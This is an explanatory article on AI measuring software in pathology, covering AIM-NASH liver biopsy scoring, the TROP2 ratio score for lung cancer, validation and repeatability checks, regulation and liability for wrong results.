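Hospitals use measuring software partly because people estimate quantities badly, so a clinician who approves the software's number after a glance provides only a weak check. Suppose a tumour's true Ki-67 index is 20% and a program reports 26%. Suppose also that a pathologist's quick estimates have no bias and a spread of 7 percentage points, as in the marble experiment, and that the pathologist objects only when the two figures differ by more than 14 points. The pathologist would object about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% if the program were exactly right and about 80% if it reported 40%. A glance can catch a very large error, but it will usually miss an error of six points, which is enough to move a patient across a treatment threshold. Anchoring on the program's number would make objections even rarer.

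### What a pathologist can check

A pathologist can check the program's work qualitatively, by judging whether it analysed the right region, whether the cells it marked are tumour cells, and whether a fold or dead tissue has distorted the result. But nobody can tell by eye whether a region holds 2,000 nuclei or 2,300, or whether one nucleus is 5% darker than another.

A pathologist can check part of the measurement by eye, by judging the program's marks one at a time. If the program has mislabelled 10% of the nuclei it marked, a pathologist who examines 50 marks chosen at random has a 0.5% chance of finding no errors (0.9⁵⁰). But 50 marks are too few to measure the error rate well, since anything from one to nine errors would be unsurprising. The pathologist also has to look for nuclei that the program failed to mark.

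*Image analysis applications* (Caldwell, Adisetiyo and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction. Pathologists can validate a complicated analysis by reviewing it if they can recognise the results, such as which areas are tumour and which are supporting tissue. For measures it describes as "pathologist impossible", such as the distances between particular cells or how unevenly a stain is distributed, the paper calls for separate studies to show that the measurement is robust. Caldwell and colleagues all worked for an image analysis company, so they had an interest in promoting such measures, but their advice puts the burden of proof on companies like theirs.

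### AIM-NASH and the one-point rule

PathAI's AIM-NASH scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH (formerly called NASH), a severe fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts the tool as an aid to a single pathologist. The FDA (2025) followed on 8 December, making AIM-NASH the first AI drug development tool it has qualified. Both decisions cover drug trials, not diagnosis in ordinary care.

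The tool scores fat in the liver cells from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen and damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4. Trials use these scores to decide who can take part and whether a drug has worked.

One group of neural networks labels each pixel of the slide image as fat, scar tissue and so on. A second group converts the pattern of labelled areas into scores. PathAI trained the first group on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists, and the second on scores from ten pathologists. As with other measuring software, a pathologist can check the labels by displaying them as colours over the image. But the score comes from a network rather than a simple count of coloured pixels, so a pathologist who agrees with every label still can't recalculate it.

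The pathologist first checks that the sample is usable and looks for signs of other disease, then reviews each score. If the pathologist's score is within one point of the tool's, the tool's score counts as accepted and stands. If the scores differ by two points, the pathologist rejects the tool's score and a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

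The rule is meant to reduce the effect of individual pathologists' biases, but one point can decide a patient's result. In a large trial of the drug resmetirom, one of the two main outcomes was an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage without worsening of the other features. Suppose the tool and the pathologist both score a patient's fibrosis as 3 at the start, and a year later the tool scores it as 2 but the pathologist still scores it as 3. The pathologist would have to accept the 2, and the patient would count as improved if the other features had not worsened.

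PathAI tested the full procedure on about 1,500 biopsies from three trials. Pathologists differed from the tool by one point on 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points on fewer than 2%. The reference standard was the score from two expert pathologists, with a third to break ties. The table gives agreement with it as weighted kappa:

| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
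|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

With the tool's help, pathologists agreed with the experts much better on inflammation and ballooning than without it, and about equally well on fat and fibrosis. Their review added almost nothing to the accuracy of the scores, as we would expect from the rule. So the evidence that the scores are accurate has to come from the validation, and the pathologist's role is to catch unusable samples, other diseases and gross errors. The rule may still be sound, because the tool agreed with the experts on inflammation and ballooning better than individual pathologists did, and letting pathologists overrule it freely might have made the scores worse.

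### Where AIM-NASH is weaker

AIM-NASH did less well on early fibrosis. For separating stages 0 and 1 from later stages, kappa was 0.50 with the tool and 0.54 for pathologists alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extended to 0.13 in the pathologists' favour, beyond the 0.1 limit PathAI had set for calling the tool "non-inferior". Only 8% of the images used to train the fibrosis labelling came from livers at stage 0 or 1.

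Pathologists using the tool correctly identified a larger share of the patients at stages 2 and 3 than pathologists working alone, by 9.3 percentage points, but correctly excluded a smaller share of the others, by 8.6 points. A trial that enrols patients at those stages could therefore include more people whom the experts would have kept out.

Checking the colours isn't always easy either. Three liver specialists examined small areas of tissue, half a millimetre across, overlaid with the tool's colours. When at least one of them saw fat in an area, all three saw it 99% of the time, but for ballooning the figure was 55%. One specialist judged the ballooning colours adequate in 72% of the areas that contained ballooning, and the other two did so in 94% and 96%. Ballooning is hard to recognise, so asking a pathologist to check the tool's marks works less well for ballooning than it would for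 brown and blue nuclei.

AIM-NASH also inherits the definitions and limits of human scoring. During training, the networks estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, and PathAI removed those tendencies from the final tool. But a mistake that all ten pathologists shared would remain, and the validation would not reveal it if the experts who set the reference standard made it too. Because the scale has only four scores for fat, a drug could also remove much of the fat without changing a patient's score.

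PathAI also rescored several completed trials with the tool alone. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the difference between the drug and placebo was statistically significant with AIM-NASH's scores but not with the pathologists'. In a semaglutide trial, the tool found a clearer relationship between dose and response, partly because the lower doses appeared less effective. The European Medicines Agency found that rescoring changed results in both directions and saw no sign of systematic bias. A more precise measurement should show a clearer trend, but nobody knows how these patients truly responded, so the rescoring cannot prove that the tool was right.

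### A score with no manual equivalent

Pathologists can score a liver biopsy themselves and compare the result with AIM-NASH's, but they can't do this with the TROP2 score. AstraZeneca developed that score to select lung cancer patients for datopotamab deruxtecan (Datroway), an antibody that binds to the protein TROP2 on tumour cells and carries chemotherapy into them.

A laboratory stains a slide for TROP2 and scans it. OncLive's *VENTANA TROP2 (EPR20043) RxDx Device Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* explains that a program then finds the tumour cells and measures how strongly each cell's membrane and cytoplasm (the material inside) are stained. It calculates a normalised membrane ratio from these measurements and compares the ratio with a preset cutoff to classify the tumour as positive or negative.

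Suppose the staining measures 60 in the membrane and 50 in the cytoplasm of one cell, and 55 in both parts of another. The two cells have the same total staining but different ratios of membrane to cytoplasm staining. Nobody could judge that difference by eye across thousands of cells. Roche, which makes the test, describes the insights from these calculations as "impossible to achieve through traditional methods" in *How AI-powered computational pathology is revolutionizing precision medicine* (2026).

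A ratio has the advantage of staying the same if a batch of stain is 10% stronger everywhere, because both measurements rise by the same proportion. But if background staining adds 10 units to both parts of the first cell, a simple ratio of membrane to cytoplasm falls from 1.20 to 1.17. An error in tracing the membrane would also change the ratio, because some of the cytoplasm would count as membrane. Roche therefore specifies the whole system, including the antibody, staining machine, scanners and algorithm.

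The main evidence comes from TROPION-Lung01, a trial that compared the drug with the chemotherapy docetaxel. According to OncLive's *Beyond the Target* (2026), patients with a positive score lived a median of 6.9 months without their cancer getting worse if they took the drug, compared with 4.1 months if they took docetaxel. The hazard ratio compares the rates of cancer worsening or death in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours the drug. It was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.79) in patients with a positive score and 1.16 (0.79 to 1.70) in those with a negative score, who showed no sign of benefit.

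If researchers had fixed the score and cutoff before the trial, chance would produce a difference this large between the two groups less than 1% of the time. But the finding came from a retrospective analysis, in which researchers can try many ways of dividing patients. Fierce Biotech's *Roche receives FDA breakthrough label for AI-powered lung cancer companion diagnostic test* reports that the companies pursued the test after the drug had failed to improve overall survival. A new trial therefore has to confirm the result.

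The score did not separate patients with EGFR-mutated tumours by how long they went without worsening. Among 68 such patients from two trials, the median was 5.8 months with a positive score and 5.7 months with a negative one. The hazard ratio was 0.95, with a wide interval from 0.53 to 1.72. All the patients were taking the drug, so the analysis can't show whether the score predicts who would do better on it than on chemotherapy. Still, the drug's American approval in lung cancer is for EGFR-mutated disease, according to Fierce Pharma's *AZ, Daiichi score 'landmark' results for ADC Datroway in triple-negative breast cancer*. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports another exploratory analysis, from a different trial, which found only a trend towards better results in patients with a positive score.

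Better tests are under way. Newsom-Davis, Melosky and colleagues (2025) describe TROPION-Lung10, whose main outcomes concern patients with a positive score, though researchers will also analyse all patients together. AstraZeneca's registry entry, *A Phase III, Randomised, Open-label, Global Study of Datopotamab Deruxtecan*, lists 675 participants. According to Oncology Pipeline's *Astra looks to confirm Datroway's turnaround*, researchers in Avanzar, a trial of 1,350 patients, balance the treatment groups by TROP2 result, which makes it easier to compare the drug's effect in positive and negative patients. Oncology Pipeline's *Datroway and Trodelvy's new breast cancer battle* reports that in another trial, TROPION-Lung07, the companies added main outcomes for TROP2-positive patients after the trial had begun.

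The FDA has given the test "breakthrough" status, which Roche's *Computational Pathology* dates to April 2025. This status speeds up development and review but is not an approval. In May 2026, a caption on Roche's website still labelled the algorithm "RUO" (research use only).

### Checks for a measuring program

A laboratory that can't rely on pathologists to notice small errors has to test the measurement itself. The simplest test is to measure the same slides several times. If the repeated results have a spread of s, two measurements of an unchanged sample should differ by less than

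repeatability limit = 1.96 × √2 × s

about 95% of the time. With a spread of 1 percentage point, the limit is 2.8 points, so a rise from 18% to 20% on a repeat measurement could easily be noise.

The result depends on how much of the process a laboratory repeats. When PathAI ran AIM-NASH five times on the same images, the scores matched perfectly. Scanning the slides again on different days, or at different sites, produced some changes:

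| Feature | Same site, different days | Three different sites | Two pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Fibrosis | 93% | 87% | 62% |

The figures show how often two scores for a slide were identical. AIM-NASH was much more consistent than the pathologists, but its fibrosis scores differed between sites in about one comparison in eight, even though all three sites scanned the same slides on the same model of scanner. PathAI had aimed to show agreement above 85% across sites, and only ballooning clearly met that target. Agreement would probably have been lower if each site had also stained its own slides.

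Repeatability tests cannot reveal a steady bias, so a laboratory also needs to audit the program against careful hand counts. The people counting should not see the program's results, which could influence them, and most of the slides should be a random sample of ordinary cases. If the differences between the program's results and the hand counts have a standard deviation of 5 points, 25 slides give a standard error of 5 / √25, or 1 point, which is small enough to detect a bias of 3 points but not a bias of 1. At one nucleus per second, counting 2,000 nuclei on each of those slides would take about 14 hours. A laboratory could count extra slides close to the treatment threshold, where errors matter most, but should analyse them separately because they are not typical.

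Control slides are a cheaper way to detect changes between audits. The laboratory includes a section from the same piece of tissue in each batch of staining and records the program's result. If the control normally measures 20%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, staff might investigate any result outside 17% to 23%. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 370 batches. But if the stain changed and added 2 points to every result, the control would fall outside those limits in only about one batch in six. Limits of 18% and 22% would catch the same change in half of all batches, but would cause a false alarm in about one batch in 20. A control slide can't reveal errors that depend on a patient's own tissue, such as lymphocytes that the program counts as tumour cells.

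After a change of scanner or software, the laboratory should measure the same slides under the old and new systems. If it measures only a few slides, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the systems agree. Suppose results are on average 0.4 points higher with the new scanner, and the changes on individual slides have a standard deviation of 3 points. With six slides, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.7 to 3.5 points, so the true shift could be large enough to matter. With 60 slides, it runs from about −0.4 to 1.2, and a laboratory that had decided in advance to accept a shift of up to 2 points could approve the scanner. The College of American Pathologists recommends at least 60 cases for comparing diagnosis on digital images with diagnosis on glass slides.

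Hand counts can't provide a reference for the TROP2 score, but a pathologist can check whether the program found tumour cells and traced their membranes correctly. Control slides and repeated scans can show whether the ratio is stable. Larvol's *VENTANA® TROP2 (EPR20043) RxDx Assay* lists a planned 3,400-participant study of agreement in the score, which had not begun recruiting in mid-2026. Only treatment trials can show whether the score selects the right patients.

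### What regulators require

The European Medicines Agency's decision on AIM-NASH covers one locked version of the tool and one scanner model, the Aperio AT2. PathAI must assess every change, and major changes, such as new equipment or a new use, require fresh validation. The agency has no procedure for amending its decision, so a drug company that uses the tool must report all changes, even minor ones, when it applies for approval of the drug. The agency worried that small changes could accumulate, and advised PathAI to consider applying for a new qualification after several major changes.

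A program can also become less accurate without being modified, because the slides or patients change. PathAI plans to compare some of the tool's scores with expert consensus and to track how often pathologists disagree with it by one or two points. A rise in one-point disagreements could reveal a problem that the acceptance rule would hide. The agency considers the wider problem of managing such changes unsolved.

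Qualifying a tool for drug trials does not exempt it from the rules on medical devices. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers most radiology software. Under it, measuring devices must be accurate and stable enough for their purpose, and their makers must state the limits of accuracy. A separate regulation covers software that analyses tissue samples and requires evidence on bias, repeatability and agreement between sites where relevant. The EU's AI Act will also require that people overseeing high-risk systems be made aware of automation bias, but its duties for medical devices do not apply yet.

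The US FDA's 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging in radiology, which is not binding, recommends that manufacturers report the bias and precision of their measurements and explain the uncertainty to users. Since late 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device, so that the manufacturer need not apply again for each change in the plan.

### Who is responsible for a wrong number

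The FDA states that pathologists using AIM-NASH are "fully responsible for final interpretation". Holding them responsible is reasonable for errors they can see, such as a score based on a damaged sample. It is harder to defend for a one-point error, since the procedure has them accept a score they might not have given themselves.

A Ki-67 index raises the same problem. A pathologist who includes carcinoma in situ in the outlined region is responsible for the resulting error, because they could have recognised it. But if a new scanner makes the program miss faint brown nuclei and adds 4 points of error, the pathologist would probably not notice on any single slide. The laboratory could have found the shift by retesting, and the manufacturer could have warned that the program had been validated only on other scanners. Holding only the pathologist responsible would do little to prevent similar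 errors.

A pathologist's signature does not settle who is legally liable, because a court may look at whether the pathologist, the laboratory and the manufacturer each took reasonable care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient can therefore claim against the manufacturer for a defect, including one caused by an update that the manufacturer controlled.

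A laboratory can make errors traceable by keeping the original image, the outlined region, the program's marks, and any change the pathologist made, and by recording the software version and settings, the scanner used, and the latest control results. Someone can then measure the slide again and find out whether the pathologist chose the wrong region or the program miscounted in the right one.
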